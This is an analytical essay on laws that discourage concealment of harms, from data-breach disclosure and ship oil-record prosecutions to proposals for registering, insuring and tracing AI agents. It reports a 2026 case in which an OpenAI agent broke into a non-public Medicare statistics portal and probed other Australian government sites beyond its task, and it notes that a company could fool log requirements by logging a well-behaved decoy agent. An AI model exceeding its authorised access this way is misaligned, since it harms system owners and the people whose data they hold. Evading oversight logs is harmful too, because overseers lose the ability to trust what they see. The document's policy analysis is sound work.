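In 2003, California became the first American state to require companies to tell people when someone had stolen their data, and by 2018 every state had such a law. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by an average of 6.1%. That suggests the laws helped victims somewhat, but the study does not show how many breaches companies still concealed.

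Counts of reports are better evidence on that question. In May 2018, European data-protection law began requiring organisations to report most breaches of personal data to a regulator within 72 hours. At the same time, Britain's maximum fine for violating data-protection law rose from £500,000 to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. The maximum for failing to report a breach was half that. The British regulator received 13,840 reports in the year to March 2019, up from 3,311 the year before. Australia made reporting compulsory in February 2018, and its regulator received about eight times as many notifications in the first full year as under the earlier voluntary scheme.

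The number of British reports quadrupled when penalties rose, because failing to report had also become an offence. If heavier penalties simply made companies conceal more, the number should have fallen. But the duty to report and the heavier fines were introduced together, so the figures cannot separate their effects. Many of the additional reports also concerned small mistakes, which are the easiest to admit.

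Companies may conceal their more serious cyber-attacks. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, compared attacks that listed American companies disclosed with attacks that they withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share prices fell by about 0.7% in the month a company disclosed an attack, and by about 3.6% in the month outsiders discovered a withheld one. Amir and colleagues infer that managers withheld the more severe attacks, but some of the larger fall may be investors' reaction to the concealment. The comparison also leaves out every attack that stayed secret.

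### OpenAI's agents and the Medicare portal

These laws mostly apply to an organisation that loses control of personal data it holds. They do not fit a company whose AI agent breaks into somebody else's computer, as happened in Australia in June 2026.

Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, reports that OpenAI asked an experimental model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figures, then discovered a way into the non-public part of a statistics service run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI says it did not authorise or intend this and has found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records.

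Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates, partly from emails and text messages that the government released in parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for security tip-offs from the public |
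| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials have heard about it |
| 23 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces the breach |

OpenAI took 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it. Australian law did not require it to report the breach. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) says that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic told parliament that reporting was at their discretion and that they would welcome a law requiring it.

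OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand the facts before it told anyone, and had since learned it was better to share partial information early (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026)). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and said it should have handled its response better. Worry about liability could also explain the month's wait, but so could slowness, and the dates don't show which. The Australian government itself took nine days to pass the news from one agency to the prime minister's office.

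The first notice was also less complete than the later account. The September email called the matter a "security vulnerability" and reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. The public statement at the end of the month lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in between, but the difference mattered to the agency because stolen credentials can let an intruder back in after the original vulnerability is fixed.

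The law did not define a reportable incident, so OpenAI also had to decide for itself what to disclose. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the company initially left out a fourth Australian site, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, because the agents' activity "seemed consistent with public access". The agents had downloaded material that appears to have been public, but they had also tried and failed to get around the site's access controls. A regulator might well want to know about failed attempts. On 2 October, OpenAI revealed another hack of an Australian government agency.

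OpenAI disclosed the breach by email when it could probably have said nothing, which is the strongest evidence against deliberate concealment. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have come to light without the email. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents. By 16 October, it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The two numbers are not directly comparable, since one case can affect several organisations, but they suggest that the public has heard about only some of the incidents.

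However, OpenAI began searching its old training and evaluation runs only after its agents broke into Hugging Face, which made the hack public five days before OpenAI confirmed its part in it. Anthropic has been less specific about its victims. It announced in July that its agents had compromised at least three organisations but, as of late September, had not named them. It told the Australian inquiry that it had searched for unauthorised access to Australian government systems and found none, but outsiders cannot check this.

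After OpenAI's disclosure, Albanese said that an inquiry would examine whether the company could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). Other companies will notice what happens to one that reported itself. A commenter on the LessWrong proposal suggested that Hugging Face had chosen not to sue OpenAI for a similar reason, because technically skilled firms are safer if others feel able to share information with them. That is a guess about Hugging Face's motives, but punishing companies that come forward does make others less willing to share information.

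In November, the Australian government said it would require AI companies to report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that the people in charge of a system did not intend. It plans to introduce a bill in 2027 and create a regulator that can impose significant penalties.

A duty to report covers only what a company discovers. OpenAI discovered the June breach in August because it had kept records of billions of runs. If it had deleted them after 30 days, it would have found nothing. Its review covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. Unless the law also requires companies to keep and search such records, a less careful company could save the money and truthfully report that it knew of no incidents.

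## Rules that make hiding cost more than coming forward

When OpenAI told the Australian government what its agent had done, it risked a prosecution that it would probably have avoided by staying silent. A rule discourages concealment only if the burden of hiding, plus the penalty the operator can still expect afterwards, is greater than the burden of coming forward.

Suppose an agent has destroyed $100,000 worth of a stranger's data. The operator pays $100,000 if they come forward. If they spend $10,000 on hiding instead, the victim has a 25% chance of finding them, so hiding costs $35,000 on average. The table shows three ways to change the operator's choice.

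| Rule | Cost of coming forward | Average cost of hiding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages only | $100,000 | $35,000 | Hide |
| $300,000 surcharge for hiding | $100,000 | $110,000 | Come forward |
| Payment cut to $30,000 for coming forward | $30,000 | $35,000 | Come forward |
| Chance of being found raised to 50%, with a $100,000 surcharge | $100,000 | $110,000 | Come forward |

Without better tracing, the surcharge has to be large because only one in four operators who hide ever pays it. It also works only if the operator can pay it. An operator who has $150,000 in assets can lose no more than that, so hiding costs them at most $45,000 on average, however large the surcharge.

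Even with the discount, the operator pays almost as much as they would have expected to pay by hiding, so they have nearly as much reason to prevent the accident. Victims as a group also do slightly better, because they collect $30,000 every time instead of $100,000 one time in four.

British traffic law punishes concealing a speeding driver's identity more heavily than it usually punishes the speeding. A driver caught on camera can usually settle the matter for £100 and three penalty points. A registered keeper who refuses to say who was driving faces a fine of up to £1,000 and six points. The heavier penalty works because the police can trace the keeper through the number plate.

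### Extra penalties for concealment

*Optimal Penalties for Concealment of Crime* (Stanley 1995) proves that whenever penalties lead offenders to spend money on hiding, a different set of penalties would do better. The better set keeps the same penalty for offenders who hide and lowers the penalty for those who don't, until offenders are slightly better off not hiding.

In the earlier example, an offender who faces a $100,000 penalty spends $16,100 on a disguise that cuts the chance of getting caught from 50% to 10%. The disguise and the expected penalty together cost $26,100. If the penalty for an undisguised offence fell to $52,000, the offender could expect to pay $26,000 without a disguise and would stop buying one. The law would deter almost as many people as before. Victims would collect $26,000 on average instead of $10,000, because the money that used to pay for disguises would go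 to them.

The proof assumes that a court can easily tell how much a caught offender did to hide, and that everyone is equally good at hiding. Stanley relaxes the first assumption by sorting methods of concealment according to whether they have lawful uses and whether a court can easily detect their use.

| | Easy to tell | Hard to tell |
|---|---|---|
| No lawful use | Radar detectors: ban or tax them, and add a penalty for using them | Forged identity documents: ban them |
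| Lawful uses | Encryption: add a penalty only when someone uses it for a crime | Soft-soled shoes: same penalty with or without them |

It is already illegal for an operator to open an account with a forged licence. But most people who use VPNs and open-weight models, like most who use encryption, have nothing to hide from a court. An operator may have kept no logs in order to hide, to save on storage or to protect customers' privacy, and a court often won't be able to tell which.

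Some concealment also prevents harm. Stanley's example is a company that illegally moves toxic waste in sealed containers. The seals make the company harder to catch, but they also keep the waste from leaking. A surcharge on everything that makes an agent harder to trace would likewise punish operators such as MJ Rathbun's for the sensible precaution of isolating the agent.

### Covering up the cover-up

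Another weakness of penalties for concealment is that people can hide the concealment too. Sanchirico gives the example of the rapper Lil' Kim, who lied to a grand jury about a shooting and then, when tried for perjury, lied to the trial jury about having lied. The bank Morgan Stanley failed to hand over emails that a court had ordered it to produce, then withheld some of the documents the court ordered it to produce about that failure.

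A heavier fine for cover-ups can give someone who has already destroyed evidence more reason to continue. Suppose the fine for any cover-up rises from $400,000 to $1 million, and this person can spend another $1,000 to destroy the traces of the first cover-up. Doing so lowers their chance of a fine for the first cover-up by two percentage points and raises their chance of a fine for the second by one. The net reduction of one point was worth $4,000 under the old fine and is worth $10,000 under the new one.

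Punishment tends to get lighter with each further layer of concealment. Lawmakers could in theory make it more severe, but courts can hardly tell the layers apart. Under the American sentencing guidelines that Sanchirico describes, obstructing justice started at offence level 14, while obstructing the investigation of that obstruction added only two levels. By committing the second obstruction, a typical defendant risked about six more months in prison for a better chance of avoiding at least eighteen.

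The penalties still have some use. They add to the expected punishment for the original offence, and someone who never starts a cover-up has none to conceal. Sanchirico accepts that total concealment could rise or fall. He would rather design investigations to exploit people's poor memories and how easily conspirators fall out.

### False records on ships

The United States has prosecuted shipping companies for concealment since the 1990s. Oily water collects in the bottom of a ship, and international rules let the crew pump it overboard only if it contains no more than 15 parts of oil per million. The crew must filter it and note each discharge in an oil record book. Some crews skip the filter when far out at sea.

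American prosecutors could not charge foreign ships over oily water they had dumped outside US waters, according to Marine Link, a shipping news site. But they could charge a ship's operator over a false record book that the crew brought into an American port. In a note on such cases, the law firm Winston & Strawn wrote that "it is the lying that provides the basis for these prosecutions". A company and its crew challenged this approach in Mobile, Alabama, ahead of a trial set for October 2015. The court ruled that the offence was entering US waters with a record book they knew was inaccurate, Winston & Strawn later reported.

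In the autumn of 2021, the tanker Clipper Saturn discharged oily water at night off Togo. The crew removed a section of pipe to do it, then put the pipe back and repainted the area to hide the work, which is a small example of Sanchirico's regress. US Coast Guard inspectors learned of the discharges in Houston four weeks later, and the owner paid $1.5 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Shipping Company Fined $1.5 Million for Oil Record Book Offense*.

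*MSC Shipmanagement Fined $1.75 Million Over Illegal Oily Waste Discharges* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the crew of the container ship MSC Samira III also got around their monitoring equipment, by running fresh water through the monitor that measures oil while they pumped dirty water overboard. A company that must keep logs of its AI agents could similarly log a well-behaved test agent while a different agent does the real work.

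Inspectors rarely discover such tricks without help. An American court can award people who report a violation up to half of the fine. In 2007, twelve crew members received $437,500 each after the tanker company Overseas Shipholding Group was fined a record $37 million, according to the Center for Public Integrity. One of them had kept a journal hidden inside another book. Whistleblowers' reports led to 76% of a sample of 100 successful prosecutions between 1993 and 2017, according to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Whistleblower Detection Credited in 76% of Last 100 APPS Cases* (2018). The law firm represents whistleblowers, but the Justice Department had also put the share at over half a few years earlier.

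The main objection to rewards is that they can prolong the harm. Maritime Professional's *Whistleblower Awards* (2012) describes crew members who gathered evidence for months and waited for an American port instead of telling their company at once. A law could discourage this by paying smaller rewards to people who wait.

These prosecutions show that the method produces convictions, but they don't show that it has reduced dumping. Nobody knows how many discharges go unreported, and new cases keep appearing after three decades. The penalties are also uneven. *Foreign operator of bulk carrier convicted for concealment of pollution* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas) reports a fine of $1.125 million for the Greek company Eurobulk and $2,000 for the chief engineer who had ordered the discharges.

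A similar law for AI agents would require companies to log what their agents do and make it a crime to show a regulator a false log. Prosecutors would not need to prove that the company was careless, or to have jurisdiction in the country where the harm occurred. The law could also punish companies for failing to report an accident. After a ship ran out of control while leaving Charleston in June 2024, MSC Shipmanagement paid $6 million for failing to report a dangerous fault immediately and for obstructing the investigation, according to Chalos & Co's *Ship Operator Fined $6 Million for Non-Report*.

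This would work best against known companies, which have offices to inspect and employees who might report them for a reward. A careless individual who works alone has no coworkers to report them, and a criminal would keep no log.

### Discounts for those who report themselves

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting Behavior* (1994) that violators will report themselves if the fine for doing so is slightly below what they would expect to pay, on average, by staying silent. The law then deters violations about as much as before, and the state saves the cost of finding the violators who report. Robert Innes (2001) added that these violators don't need to spend money on hiding.

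The charge for coming forward is hard to set because some operators hide better than others. Suppose a skilled operator expects to pay $35,000 by hiding and a clumsy one expects to pay $70,000. A charge of $34,000 would bring in both but cut the clumsy operator's expected payment by about half, while a charge of $69,000 would bring in only the clumsy one. If most careless operators have made no preparations to hide, as seems likely, a small discount would bring in most of them and weaken deterrence only slightly.

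People may also confess to small violations to draw attention away from large ones. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces fines for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) found that the violations companies reported were disproportionately minor. An AI company could publish many trivial incidents and leave out the serious one. Reduced fines should therefore apply only to the violations a company discloses, and the regulator should keep looking for others.

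The best-known success of such rules is against cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree to fix prices. Since 1993, the first company to confess to American authorities before an investigation starts has escaped criminal charges, and so have its employees who cooperate. Applications for leniency rose from about one a year to at least one a month. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Nathan Miller, 2009) found that the number of cartels discovered rose at first and then fell below its old level. This is consistent with the policy exposing existing cartels and then discouraging new ones, but discoveries could also have fallen because cartels learned to hide better.

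Much of the policy's force comes from giving full immunity only to the first member to confess, which makes each member worry that another will confess first. Someone who runs an agent alone doesn't have this worry. A company that deploys an agent and the provider of its model might worry about each other, because each holds records that could incriminate the other. Members of a criminal gang might also worry, but a gang that uses agents in place of accomplices has fewer people who could confess.

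A law can be lenient to offenders who confess and still compensate their victims. A cartel member that confesses in the United States still owes its customers compensation, but if it helps them with their claims, it pays only their actual losses instead of triple damages. An AI law could likewise waive the fine for an operator who promptly reports an accident, while leaving the victim's claim intact. In the opening example, though, compensation alone makes hiding worthwhile, so the operator would still hide if the fine were waived, unless something else made hiding harder.

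Haykel discusses a larger concession, which is to give companies immunity from liability if they accept outside audits and disclose how they work. Immunity would remove their reason to conceal test results. It would also remove much of their reason to take precautions that the auditors do not check, and victims would need some other source of compensation. Anonymous operators could not take up the offer, because nobody can audit them.

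### Letting courts assume the worst

A court can also assume that missing evidence would have helped the other side, which lawyers call an adverse inference. A company has good reason to produce logs that would clear it, so refusing to produce them is some evidence against it.

A company can expect to gain by withholding its logs unless the court is certain to infer that they would have proved the claim. Suppose the logs would prove a claim for $1 million. If the company withholds them and the court has a 70% chance of drawing the inference, the company expects to lose $700,000, which is $300,000 less than if it had disclosed them. If the court always draws the inference, the company loses $1 million either way. Disclosure becomes the better choice only if a company that withholds logs must also pay a penalty, or at least the victim's legal costs.

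In American federal courts, a judge can tell jurors to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only after finding that the company meant to deprive its opponent of them. The duty to preserve records begins when a lawsuit becomes foreseeable, so a company that routinely deletes its agents' logs after 30 days will usually avoid this penalty.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes further. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. A claim can proceed as follows:

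1. The victim presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. The court orders the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
3. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
4. The company can try to prove otherwise.

The victim still has to show that the defect caused the damage. But if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the victim shows they are likely. This could matter a great deal for AI agents, whose actions are often hard to explain even with complete logs.

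The Directive has no track record yet, and it has gaps. A company must disclose only the evidence it has, so unless another law requires logs, it may benefit from keeping none. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damaged property or lost data that they did not use professionally, so a small business whose files an agent deleted cannot claim. The Directive covers those who make and sell products, so it does not cover a person who merely runs an agent badly. Courts also cannot draw an inference against an operator whom nobody has found.

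Companies object that a presumption could make an innocent firm pay because its records were incomplete. The right to rebut the presumption helps, but it is less useful to a small firm that cannot afford experts.

### Duties before anything goes wrong

Tabbach and Nussim find that regulating concealment in advance reduces both concealment and crime, whereas punishing it afterwards can increase both. Punishing it afterwards raises the expected penalty for concealing, but also gives offenders more reason to conceal well. A rule that raises the price of a disguise in advance doesn't have this side effect, because someone who has paid more for a false account gains nothing extra by hiding the purchase. Concealment and crime also tend to rise and fall together, so making disguises more expensive discourages the crimes they would have covered.

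#### A registered company for every agent

Arbel and colleagues propose the most ambitious duty of this kind. They would create a new form of company, the "A-corp", which AI agents run and identifiable people own. It could hold property, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. It would work roughly like this:

1. A person registers the company and puts their ownership on record.
2. The owner gives a managing agent a secret digital key that lets it act for the company.
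3. The managing agent gives other agents limited permissions, for example to make purchases of up to $100.
4. A bank or shop checks an agent's signature and permissions against a public register before dealing with it.

The company would be liable for everything its agents did in its name, even if an agent exceeded its instructions. A shop would see only that the agent belonged to a registered company. It would learn the owner's name only if a legal process required it, much as a shop that accepts a credit card need not know much about the cardholder.

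Arbel and colleagues expect some owners to register voluntarily, because limited liability would usually cap their losses at what they had put into the company. If the operator in the opening example had put $20,000 into a registered company, they would lose at most $20,000 by staying visible, compared with $35,000 by hiding. But a victim with $100,000 of damage would also receive at most $20,000. Arbel and colleagues would let courts pursue owners personally in some cases, and would consider unlimited liability if experience showed it was needed.

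They do not think voluntary registration would be enough. A pedestrian cannot choose which AI-driven car hits them, and a money launderer would rather not know who is on the other side of a deal. They would eventually require registration for agents that take significant actions, and require businesses to check for it. A business that failed to check could share liability for the harm.

The proposal works best for purchases, loans and contracts, where the other party can refuse to deal with an unregistered agent. It works less well for the accidents that liability law most needs to address. An agent can break into a server without showing credentials, so the register would help only if the agent had needed them earlier, for example to rent a computer or open an account. An owner could also pay somebody else to appear on the register.

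The politics may be difficult too. The United States no longer requires companies created there to report their owners to the Treasury. Arbel and colleagues want AI-run companies to disclose more than most American companies now have to.

#### Checking customers

A less ambitious rule would make model providers and hosting companies verify who their customers are, as banks do. Some already do this in part. In April 2025, OpenAI began asking some business customers for government-issued ID before they could use its most advanced models. Checks by hosting companies would also cover people who run large open-weight models on rented machines, but not those who run smaller ones at home.

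Identity checks have a mixed record in other industries. Checks by cryptocurrency exchanges helped the FBI build its cases over the Bitfinex theft and IntelBroker. In research for *Global Shell Games* (2012), however, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and emailed thousands of firms that set up companies for clients. Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for none. Firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain complied less often than those in tax havens. Reminding firms of the rules and penalties did not make them more careful.

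A duty to check customers' identities needs inspectors who pose as customers, because providers will otherwise be tempted to accept whatever document they get. Even good checks would mostly affect careless individuals, who would have to give their real names to use an agent. Checks will not stop determined criminals, who can buy stolen identities, but the purchase raises their costs and creates another transaction for investigators to find.

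#### Insurance

Compulsory insurance changes the operator's choice most directly. Suppose the operator in the opening example has a policy that covers everything above the first $5,000. Coming forward costs $5,000 and hiding still costs at least $10,000, so hiding is more expensive however large the damages are. The victim receives the full $100,000 even if the operator has no savings. The insurer can also refuse to pay unless the operator reports the accident promptly and keeps logs.

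However, an operator who loses only $5,000 has less reason to be careful. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, found that wider car insurance led to more deaths on American roads. Insurers can counter this by raising premiums after an accident or requiring operators to restrict what their agents may do. Premiums will be hard to set at first because nobody has many years of accident data for agents.

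Some people would not buy a policy. Nearly every American state requires car insurance and cars have number plates, yet about one driver in seven was uninsured in 2022, according to the Insurance Research Council. To enforce a similar duty for agents, model providers or platforms would have to ask for proof of insurance before giving an agent access to payments or other people's systems. Companies and careless individuals would mostly comply, but criminals would not, and insurers generally refuse to cover deliberate crimes anyway.

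### Making an intermediary pay

When a victim cannot find the operator, the law can hold a more easily identified company liable instead. Under the Product Liability Directive, a victim who cannot identify a responsible company inside the European Union can ask the distributor to name one, or to name its own supplier. If the distributor does not do so within a month, it becomes liable. A similar rule for agents would make a model provider or hosting company pay for an accident unless it could name the customer.

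Tabbach and Nussim argue that liability for lawyers and accountants who help to conceal offences works like regulation imposed before the offence. The helpers charge more or refuse the job, so the main offender finds it harder to hide. A model provider would respond similarly if it were liable for damage by customers who cannot be found. Suppose 100,000 of its customers run agents, and each year ten of them cause $50,000 of damage each and cannot be found. The provider would owe $500,000 a year. If it could prevent this by checking every customer at $3 each, it would spend $300,000 on the checks. At $10 each, the checks would cost $1 million, so it would prefer to pay the victims, who would be compensated either way.

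The rule reaches careless individuals and some criminals through the companies they depend on, even when they give false names. It works less well when an agent uses several companies. For instance, someone harmed by an agent's blog post may know only which platform hosted it, and American law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users publish. If the law made every company involved liable, each might pay to check the same customer.

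Providers might also turn away lawful customers whose work looks risky, such as security researchers. A provider would bear the whole cost of an accident but earn only a small fee from each customer, so it would have little reason to accept anyone it had doubts about. Making providers liable only when they cannot name the customer would reduce this pressure, because they could serve customers they had identified without being liable for their accidents.

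A compensation fund does not need to blame any particular company. British motor insurers jointly finance the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which pays people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers. A levy on model providers could do the same for victims of hidden operators. Haykel discusses funds that compensate victims without finding anyone at fault. They pay quickly, but they weaken the reason to take care if they replace liability altogether. Cohen and Dehejia estimated that American no-fault laws, which limit drivers' liability for accidents, increased road deaths by about 6%. A fund that paid only when nobody could find the operator, and then tried to recover the money, would weaken the reason to take care much less.

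### What lawful users lose

Compulsory identification affects everyone who uses an agent, and very few of them will cause serious harm. Some users, such as an employee preparing to report a crime at work or a person hiding from a violent partner, have good reasons to stay anonymous. Providers can keep names confidential until a court asks for them, but they can't guarantee that nobody will steal the names.

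South Korea tried something similar in 2007, when it began requiring large websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments. By the regulator's count, malicious comments fell only from 13.9% to 13.0% of the total in the following year. In 2011, hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users from one internet company. The Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the law in 2012. It found no clear reduction in illegal posts and noted that users had moved to foreign websites.

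Keeping a customer's name on file is less intrusive than reading what the customer writes. But a provider that is liable for every accident its customers cause has a strong reason to read their conversations for signs of trouble. Making it liable only when it cannot identify the customer removes that reason and so protects privacy better, although it also gives the provider less incentive to stop an accident it could have foreseen.

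Compulsory checks could also drive operators to open-weight models and foreign hosts. Suppose providers can currently name 80% of operators, and the checks would raise this to 95% of those who stay. If more than 16% of operators left for services where nobody could trace them, victims could find fewer operators than before.

Whether so many would leave depends on what they are avoiding. Few customers of attack-for-hire websites hid their connections, even after police raids. But when Britain began requiring pornography sites to check visitors' ages in July 2025, Proton reported that sign-ups for its VPN rose by more than 1,400%, and VPNs were soon among the most downloaded apps in the country. Those visitors were doing nothing illegal, but they faced the check every time, whereas the attack-for-hire customers faced only a remote risk of a police investigation.

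Ordinary operators may have a stronger reason to hide from a demand for identification today than from liability for an accident that will probably never happen. Lawmakers can weaken that incentive by requiring identification only for agents that can spend substantial sums or change other people's systems. Arbel and colleagues suggest a similar, lighter version of their own scheme, confined to areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure. Someone who uses an agent to summarise the news would not have to give a name, and so would have no reason to look for a provider that doesn't ask for one.
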